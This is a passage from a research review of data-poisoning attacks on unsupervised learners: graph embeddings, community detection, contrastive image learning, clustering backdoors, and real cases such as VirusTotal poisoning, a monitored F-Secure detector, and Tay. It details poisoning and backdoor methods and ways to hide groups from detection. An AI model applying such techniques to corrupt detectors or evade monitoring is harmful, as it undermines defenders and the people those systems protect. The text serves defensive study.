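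Adding one link affects many walks. If a node has four links, a walk that reaches it takes each link with probability 1/4. A fifth link lowers this to 1/5 for every walk that passes through, and the node's other neighbours can now reach the new neighbour in two steps. To measure the effect of a single change directly, an attacker would have to generate new walks and retrain. A network of 2,810 nodes has almost four million pairs of nodes to try.

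Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, found a way to avoid the retraining. They rely on an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing a table. Let A be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes, and let D hold each node's number of links on its diagonal. With P = D⁻¹A, the entries of Pʳ are the probabilities that a walk from one node is at another after r steps. DeepWalk in effect compresses log(max(M, 1)), where

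M = c(P + P² + … + Pᵀ)D⁻¹.

Here T is the largest number of steps at which two nodes on a walk still count as close, and c is a scaling factor. As in PCA, the compression keeps the K strongest patterns. The attacker tries to maximize the error, which depends on the strength of the patterns left out.

Bojchevski and Günnemann leave out the logarithm and estimate the strengths from the eigenvalues λ that solve Au = λDu. Adding a link between nodes i and j changes each eigenvalue by approximately

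2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²),

and removing a link has the opposite effect. The attacker calculates the eigenvalues and their vectors u once, and can then estimate the effect of any change with a few multiplications.

Suppose a network has two groups of 50 nodes, and each node has 19 links inside its group and one to the other group. The vector that separates the groups has λ = 0.9, with entries of 0.022 in one group and −0.022 in the other. A new link between the groups lowers λ by 0.0019, while a new link inside a group raises it by 0.0001.

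Across 20,000 possible changes, the estimated error had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. The attack ranks the changes by this estimate and makes the highest-ranked ones, which takes a few seconds.

### Damage to later tasks

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the attack on two networks of scientific papers, Cora (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110), and on 1,222 political blogs. They retrained the embedding after each attack and measured how well a simple classifier could sort the nodes by topic or political leaning. Adding 6% more links to the blog network reduced the classifier's performance by more than 23%.

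To test whether the damage carries over to other methods, they removed 500 links chosen to harm DeepWalk, which made up 6.3% of all links in Cora and 13.6% in Citeseer. The table shows the resulting change in F1 score, in percent, alongside the change from removing the 500 most central links.

| Method | Cora, chosen links | Cora, central links | Citeseer, chosen links | Citeseer, central links |
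|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, by compression | −5.2 | −0.7 | −9.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepWalk, from walks | −4.7 | −1.2 | −11.5 | −2.3 |
| node2vec | −3.5 | −0.6 | −10.2 | −1.0 |
| Spectral embedding | −4.6 | −0.5 | −4.6 | +0.4 |
| Label propagation | −9.0 | −2.7 | −6.3 | −3.2 |
| Graph convolutional network | −2.3 | −0.6 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The last two methods also learn from some labels, but this did not protect them. The chosen links did not stand out by their centrality or by the number of links their nodes had, so a defender couldn't find them with a simple filter. Still, the losses are modest given that the attacker sees the whole network and removes up to a seventh of it.

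Attacks on a single node did more damage. When a classifier guided the choice of links, the attacks caused 78% of Cora's papers to be misclassified, compared with 34% for random changes. Each attack could change as many links as the node had, plus three. Bojchevski and Günnemann describe this budget as too small to change a node's number of links noticeably, but a paper with two links could end up with seven.

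Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used the same equivalence differently in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*. They treated each link as a weight between 0 and 1, gradually adjusted all the weights in the direction that helps the attacker, and then added the missing links whose weights were closest to 1. They attacked DeepWalk and LINE, another embedding method, and measured how well the vectors predicted hidden links. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing in this test.

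| Data and method | Clean | 300 random links added | 300 chosen links added | 300 chosen links removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 | 0.835 |
| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.433 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.570 | 0.880 |

These losses are larger partly because the attacker knew which pairs the test would use, though the attack could not alter those pairs directly. Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack does not target a particular task. When they instead targeted link prediction on Cora, changing about 12.5% of the links reduced performance by almost 10%.

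Sun and colleagues found that adding links did more harm than removing them, while Bojchevski and Günnemann found the opposite for link prediction. Neither group explains the difference, and their ways of choosing links differ too much to establish which change is more harmful.

In a test on 1,000 researchers in machine learning and security, only 3.6% of the links between co-authors crossed between the two fields, but 39 of the first 40 links that Sun and colleagues' attack added did. The test shows that the damage comes from these added links, which connect groups that the learner would otherwise keep apart, as bridge points do in clustering.

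Some attacks hardly need the mathematics. To make two nodes look more similar, one attack mostly linked each node to the other's neighbours. Links chosen using a standard ranking of important nodes worked about as well.

### Hiding a group

Community detection finds densely linked groups, as community discovery did for Pleiades. Many algorithms search for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected if the links were random. In the network with two groups of 50, 95% of the links are inside a group and about half would be by chance, so the modularity is 0.45.

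Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, tested a rule that people could follow without any technical knowledge. Members of the group cut some of the links among themselves and add links to outsiders. To measure success, the researchers average two scores. The crowd score is the share of outsiders who end up in a community with at least one member. The spread score is

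(q − 1)/((k − 1)m),

where k is the number of communities found, q is the number that contain members, and m is the largest number of members in any one of them. Suppose ten people hide among 100 outsiders, and the algorithm finds five communities. If five members are in each of two communities, along with 40 outsiders in total, the spread score is 1/(4 × 5) = 0.05, the crowd score is 0.4 and the average is 0.225.

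Waniek and colleagues tested the rule against seven algorithms. They used networks that included those of the people behind the Madrid train bombings and the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, as well as parts of Facebook and Twitter. Each test began with a group that the algorithm had found exactly. The rule hid these groups with varying success, and Infomap was the hardest algorithm to evade. The balance between cutting and adding links made little difference. A group can therefore choose the balance that suits it, which is useful because outsiders may refuse friendship requests and cutting links means giving up real relationships.

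Fionda and Pirrò (2016), in *From Community Detection to Community Deception*, choose the links more carefully. One of their methods makes the change that lowers modularity most. The other uses a measure they call safeness. For a member of a group of n people, it is

½ × (reachable − inside)/(n − 1) + ½ × outside/(inside + outside),

where "inside" and "outside" are the member's numbers of links to members and outsiders, and "reachable" is the number of members they can reach through the group. In a group of six, a member with four links inside and one outside gains 0.125 by cutting an inside link, provided that everyone can still reach everyone else. Adding an outside link gains only 0.067.

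Fionda and Pirrò allowed one to four changes and tested nine detection algorithms. Safeness generally hid the group better than the modularity method, which sometimes cut a member off from the rest of the group. Small groups in large networks were the easiest to hide. However, their measure of success penalises broken groups, which favours safeness because it was designed to avoid breaking them.

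Lowering modularity is also a doubtful goal. In *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a network with communities of 100, 50, 25, 15 and 10 nodes and a modularity of 0.41. Splitting the largest community in half raised the modularity to 0.73, although the new grouping differed substantially from the original. If success were measured only by a fall in modularity, that attack would count as a failure.

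### A learned attack

In *Adversarial Attack on Community Detection by Hiding Individuals*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can't see the output of the real detection algorithm. The attacker trains a substitute, a neural network that divides the graph's nodes into communities with few links between them. A second neural network proposes links to change. It receives a reward when the substitute puts the nodes the attacker wants to hide in different communities, and a penalty when the changes disturb the rest of the graph. The attacker alternates between training the two networks.

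Li and colleagues tested the attack on networks of co-authors and of people who had exchanged payments through Tencent, the Chinese internet company. They selected 100 targets, ten from each of ten communities, and allowed ten link changes. On the smaller co-author network, the attack had a spread score of 13.7% and a crowd score of 52%, compared with 6.4% and 41% for the cut-and-add rule. They probably hid each set of ten targets separately, because the spread score for 100 people in ten communities can't exceed 10%.

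On the smaller payment network, the spread scores were almost equal, at about 3.3%. When the researchers tested the altered networks on two other detection methods, the learned attack had the best result on six of eight scores. They don't give the scores before any attack, so readers can tell which attack hid people best but not how much difference any of them made.

In one example, the attack separated two researchers by deleting a link that involved neither of them. Such a change may be hard to notice, but people trying to hide this way would have to persuade someone else to end a relationship. The table compares what each attack requires.

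| Attack | What the attacker must see | Links the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Whole network | Any; weaker if half the nodes are off limits |
| Sun and colleagues | Whole network | Any except the target pairs |
| Waniek and colleagues | Members' own links | Members' own |
| Fionda and Pirrò, safeness | Members' own links | Members' own |
| Fionda and Pirrò, modularity | Communities in the whole network | Members' own |
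| Li and colleagues | Whole network | Any |
| Fang and colleagues | Whole network | Any, but each node keeps its number of links |

Users of a social network usually can't see all of it, unlike the company that runs it. The simple rules are therefore more realistic for people trying to hide, even where they work less well.

People who hide from community detection may be dissidents or criminals. Fionda and Pirrò give the example of activists avoiding a protest-monitoring system developed by a pro-Kremlin group, and Waniek and colleagues mention both oppressed activists and terrorists. *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (2023), which covers hiding one member instead of a whole group, warns that criminals could use such methods. Defences against these methods could expose protest groups as well as money-laundering rings.

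Research on both attacks and defences continues. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) treats community detection as a game between attacker and defender, and *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) is about hiding groups from neural networks that learn from links.

### Poisoning images without labels

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images. It makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give both versions similar vectors and to give different images different ones. If z and z′ are the vectors for two versions of one image, the training minimises

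−log[exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / Σ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ)],

where s measures similarity, τ is a fixed setting, and the sum covers all the other versions in the batch, including z′. A simple classifier can later use the vectors with a set of labelled images.

Earlier poisons for labelled images added faint noise that revealed each image's class, so the network learned the noise and ignored the content. These poisons don't work well when the network trains without labels. One reduced the accuracy of ordinary supervised training to 8.7%, but SimCLR, a contrastive method, still reached 81.5%.

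He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, designed noise for the contrastive task. They search for a perturbation δ(x) for each image x and for the network's weights θ at the same time:

minimise L(θ; x + δ(x)) over θ and δ, with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255.

L is the contrastive loss, so the noise makes the training task easier. The network can match two versions of an image by their noise without learning what the image shows. The search alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise. It also accounts for the cropping and colour changes, so that the noise still works after them.

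Poisoning every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, cut SimCLR's accuracy from 91.8% to 44.9%. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.4%. Two other contrastive methods also fell from about 92%, MoCo to 55.1% and BYOL to 56.9%. Noise made separately for each image did the most damage to SimCLR, but MoCo trained on the same images still reached 82%. Noise shared by all images of a class transferred better between methods, but the attacker needs the labels to make it.

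The attack depends on altering nearly all the training images. The table compares SimCLR trained on the partly poisoned set with SimCLR trained on only the clean images in that set.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy with the poisoned images | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
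| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

Altering half the images or fewer does little more harm than leaving them out. An outsider who contributes a few altered images would therefore achieve almost nothing. He and colleagues mainly have in mind the owner of a data set, such as a hospital, who wants to share images without letting others train models on them.

Anyone who still wants to train on the images can remove much of the poison. The best defence deletes a quarter of each image's pixels at random and fills them in from the rest. It raised accuracy on the fully poisoned set from 44.9% to 85.6%. Adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately disturbed images, reached 79.3%. These tests did not use poison designed to withstand the defence.

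### A backdoor in deep clustering

The attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer images. A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger, here a small patch pasted onto an image. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Deep contrastive clustering uses the same matching task and trains the network to assign both versions of an image to the same cluster. If the patch survives the cropping and colour changes, the network can use it to match the two versions, and the cluster training reinforces the association.

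The researchers poisoned three sets of photographs and measured clustering accuracy with and without the trigger.

| Images poisoned | ImageNet-10, clean / triggered | ImageNet-Dogs, clean / triggered | STL-10, clean / triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5% / 89.0% | 36.6% / 36.5% | 74.8% / 74.5% |
| 5% | 88.9% / 86.8% | 40.5% / 16.7% | 78.7% / 9.3% |
| 10% | 88.4% / 73.3% | 25.1% / 10.1% | 76.5% / 10.4% |
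| 20% | 90.2% / 58.4% | 35.1% / 7.2% | 74.5% / 8.4% |

Any accuracy test would reveal the poison used by He et al., but a test on clean images would usually miss this one, except on the dog breeds at 10%, where clean accuracy also fell sharply.

Clustering accuracy is normally calculated with the best possible matching of clusters to classes, which can't give a score below 10% when there are ten of each. Zhou and colleagues probably kept the matching from the clean images. If so, the low STL-10 scores mean that the trigger moved images into the wrong clusters, but not necessarily that it scattered them at random.

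Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to labels, but the attacker in their main test was stronger, giving each class its own trigger during training and then pasting mismatched triggers onto the test images. Poisoning a single class of ImageNet-10 was less effective, reducing accuracy from 89.3% to 80.5% when the trigger appeared on images from other classes.

They partly repaired a poisoned model by training it to imitate a clean one on a hand-checked tenth of the data. On ImageNet-10, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%. But a defender who already had a clean model for the same task could use that model instead.

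## Reports from deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. Public reports of poisoning outside the laboratory are rare, and the best known involve antivirus companies.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website that shows anyone who submits a file which antivirus products flag it, and shares suspicious files with security companies. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case called "VirusTotal Poisoning", reported by researchers at the security company McAfee. They noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived through a virus-sharing platform within a short time.

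The samples shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a publicly available tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies began classifying them as the ransomware.

MITRE says the samples poisoned the training data for the companies' models, but the entry cites no references and doesn't identify any model that got worse. The culprit and motive are unknown, and someone may simply have wanted to see which variants the products would miss. The companies were assigning family names, so a model trained on these files would probably have had labels. A tool like Malheur, which compares programs by what they do when they run, would have learned little from files that don't run.

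### Harmless files that set off false alarms

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of tricking rival products into flagging harmless files. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a republication of the story, lists Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets. The former employees said some products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. They also said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks to punish smaller rivals for copying his software.

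Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign, but acknowledged a public experiment in 2010 in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal to show that companies were copying each other's verdicts. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015), Reuters reported that a German computer magazine created ten harmless files, rather than 20, and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Reuters said that as many as 14 companies declared the files dangerous within a week and a half.

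Boris Sharov, head of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and told them the files were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and about half of all products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web had never labelled them malicious. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals, and questioned the timing of the anonymous accusations.

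There is better evidence that somebody was causing false alarms on purpose. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had already told Reuters that unknown parties were trying to cause them, according to another copy of the story in the Lincoln Daily News. BGR's *World's Top Antivirus Firm Accused Of Sabotaging Microsoft And Other Rivals* reports that Microsoft's antivirus software quarantined printer files in 2013, and that Microsoft then found it was wrongly flagging thousands of harmless files. Kaspersky Lab said it was also affected in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents, but Kaspersky Lab said in 2015 that it was still unclear who was responsible.

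The result resembled the allergy attack on worm filters, because the defence blocked its own users' files. But these products were mostly copying labels from one another, so the incidents are weak evidence about learners that have no labels. In a later laboratory study, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious patterns to harmless apps so that antivirus products would flag them. These false labels contaminate the training data of any classifier that relies on those products for its labels.

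### Three months with a live detector

The most detailed account of a deployed system that learns without labels comes from the Finnish security company F-Secure. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, describes a detector that monitors which programs launch which others. Each participating computer sends its launch counts to a server, which adds them up and retrains the model daily. A launch is suspicious if both programs are common but the combination is rare, as when Microsoft Word starts a command prompt. The alarm thresholds are fixed percentiles of the scores, so they also depend on unlabelled data.

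F-Secure's researchers first attacked the detector themselves, using reports from 3,149 computers. A single computer could make a suspicious launch look ordinary by reporting a large count for it. Using the median count from the computers that reported the launch, instead of the total, stopped this attack but failed in every test with ten attacking computers. At most five honest computers had reported each launch, so the attackers only had to outnumber those five rather than make up half of all 3,149.

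The researchers then built a filter that learns what a normal report looks like and discards unusual ones. It caught all 1,000 poisoned reports in each of the single-attacker tests. They ran it on live data for three months, and on an average day it flagged about 40 of more than 40,000 reports.

A few dozen computers set off the filter repeatedly, and the researchers investigated 20 of them without confirming a poisoning attack. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, and ten were running rare software or had recently installed or updated something. Two were undergoing authorised security tests, one belonged to a user whose work probably involved analysing malware, one was malfunctioning, and one showed nothing unusual.

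The trial can't rule out attempts to poison the detector, because the researchers assumed that no attack was taking place. Most flagged reports were single submissions from different computers. The researchers attributed these to one-off events and didn't describe checking any of them individually, even though one report was enough to poison the model in their own tests. The filter had also learned what was normal from a week of live reports, so it would have treated any poison among them as normal.

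There appears to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an attacker corrupted the baseline of a monitoring system. MITRE added at least ten cases to its catalogue in June and July 2026, covering events from March 2025 onwards. All ten were researchers' demonstrations, mostly against AI assistants and the software around them.

### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

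Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. They asked which attack on machine learning would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model theft with six. The votes total 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. The question was about damage, not likelihood, and one security analyst thought such attacks looked futuristic compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

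Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked so high because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, which it learned to repeat to others, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Tay is a clear case of deliberate poisoning through unlabelled messages. However, its abusive output was visible to everyone, whereas a poisoned anomaly detector fails by not raising an alert.

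Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and also found that poisoning was the most feared attack. About 17% of respondents said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only two described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems retrained to give false outputs. The other said that a partner company's employees, who feared losing their jobs to automation, had delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data, which isn't possible in a system without labels.

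A third respondent had seen an overrepresented malware family make a new model worse than the previous one, and blamed a badly configured filter rather than an attacker. McAfee's investigation had also begun with an unusual number of samples from one family. Investigators can't tell from the number of samples alone whether somebody planted them.

Only 14.4% of the respondents, or about 20 people, used unsupervised learning, which is too few to show that poisoning is rare in such systems. Even if they were a random sample and none had ever seen an attack, up to 14% of all such users could have seen one, at 95% confidence. The sample also wasn't random, because Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and online communities, including one for a machine learning security testing toolkit. People interested in the subject may therefore have been more likely to respond.

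The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given by 14 respondents, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. That may be true of a hospital that collects its own clinical data, but not of a detector that learns from strangers' traffic. One respondent who used AI for security considered tampering with training data one of the best ways to evade the system.

### Do attackers have easier routes?

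Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. (A gradient measures how small changes to an input would change the model's output.) They reason that attackers will choose the method that works with the fewest resources, and that the model is often only one of several defences they must get past.

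Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used gradient calculations and found none. They also examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector couldn't classify with confidence, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the others used tricks that had been known for decades. They say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

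This evidence concerns evasion, as does *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which applies the same argument to network intrusion detectors. Poisoning often needs no gradients, since an attacker can send random chaff or repeat one packet in every training slice. An absence of gradient attacks therefore doesn't imply an absence of poisoning.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) puts the likelihood of poisoning near zero, based on the researchers' own judgement. They looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers without full knowledge of the system and found none. But they excluded any case in MITRE's catalogue without a detailed independent reference, which would exclude the VirusTotal case as it now stands.

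Poisoning can be slow and uncertain, which is still a good reason to expect little of it. A boiling-frog attack can take weeks, and the attacker may not know when the detector retrains or whether the poison worked. Stealing a password could be faster and avoid the detector. The argument is weaker where poisoning takes only a few packets, as it did with Anagram, or where the attacker doesn't want to break in. For example, someone who wants to discredit a competitor's product may find a few doctored files the easiest route.

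### Would anyone notice?

The alternative explanation is that successful poisoning leaves few traces. If a detector misses an intrusion, the operator may never learn of it, or may hear of it from another source and conclude that the detector wasn't good enough. The operator may also see no warning in the false positive rate, as in Cretu and colleagues' test with an attack in every slice.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare. If operators recognised and publicly reported one successful poisoning in a hundred, fifty such attacks would still have a 60% chance of producing no report (0.99⁵⁰). Attacks that cause false alarms are much easier to notice, because customers complain when, for example, their printers stop working. The best-known cases involve visible errors, which fits the explanation that other attacks go unnoticed, but there are too few cases to rule out that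 attacks are rare.

NIST's 2025 guidance is less helpful for unsupervised learners than for systems with labels. NIST considers availability poisoning usually detectable because it sharply lowers standard performance measures such as precision and recall, but calculating those measures requires labelled test data. To prevent the damage, NIST recommends sanitising the training data (citing Cretu and colleagues' voting method) and using robust training algorithms. An operator can do both without labels but will have trouble telling whether they worked.

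### What logs could reveal

The two explanations predict different things about a detector's history. To check them, an operator would need to save every version of the model and its threshold, along with each training item, its source and the score it received on arrival. If the operator later learned of an intrusion by some means other than the detector, they could run the recorded attack through the old models.

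| Check | Attacker evaded the detector or went around it | Attacker poisoned the detector | Normal behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would older models have flagged the attack? | No | Yes, until the poisoning took effect | Perhaps |
| Where did the items that changed the model come from? | No relevant change | Probably a few sources, or sources linked to the intruder | Many unrelated sources |
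| What happened to those items after the attack? | No relevant change | They may stop | They usually continue |

Retraining an old model without the suspect items would be a stronger test. If the retrained detector flags the attack, those items caused the miss, although only their source and timing can suggest whether somebody planted them. An operator could also keep a fixed set of known attacks out of the training data and test every new model on it. A steady fall in detection would be a warning, but poison aimed at a different kind of attack might not affect how many of these the model detects.

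Some of these records take up little space. A PCA detector with four components for Abilene's 54 links consists of 271 numbers, including the averages and the threshold. A year of weekly models and all their training rows would come to fewer than six million numbers. But each row adds up the traffic of all users, so an operator could see from these logs that the model had turned towards one flow, without being able to tell who caused it. Finding the sender would require records of individual connections, which are much larger and raise privacy problems. F-Secure's researchers could trace unusual reports because each computer submitted its reports separately.

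MITRE recommends recording the source of every data set and all changes to it, and logging a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Those recommendations don't tell operators to keep old models, which they need to replay an attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* proposes cryptographically signing each item and its label, so that any later change can be detected, and returning to an earlier version of the data after an attack. Signatures would expose tampering with archived data, but a poisoned request that arrives through the normal channel would also receive a valid signature.

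Few organisations seem likely to have such records. Only three of the 25 that gave Kumar and colleagues a clear answer said that they secured their machine-learning systems. Kumar and colleagues also list as an open question whether investigators should collect the model file, the training data or the queries as evidence after an attack.
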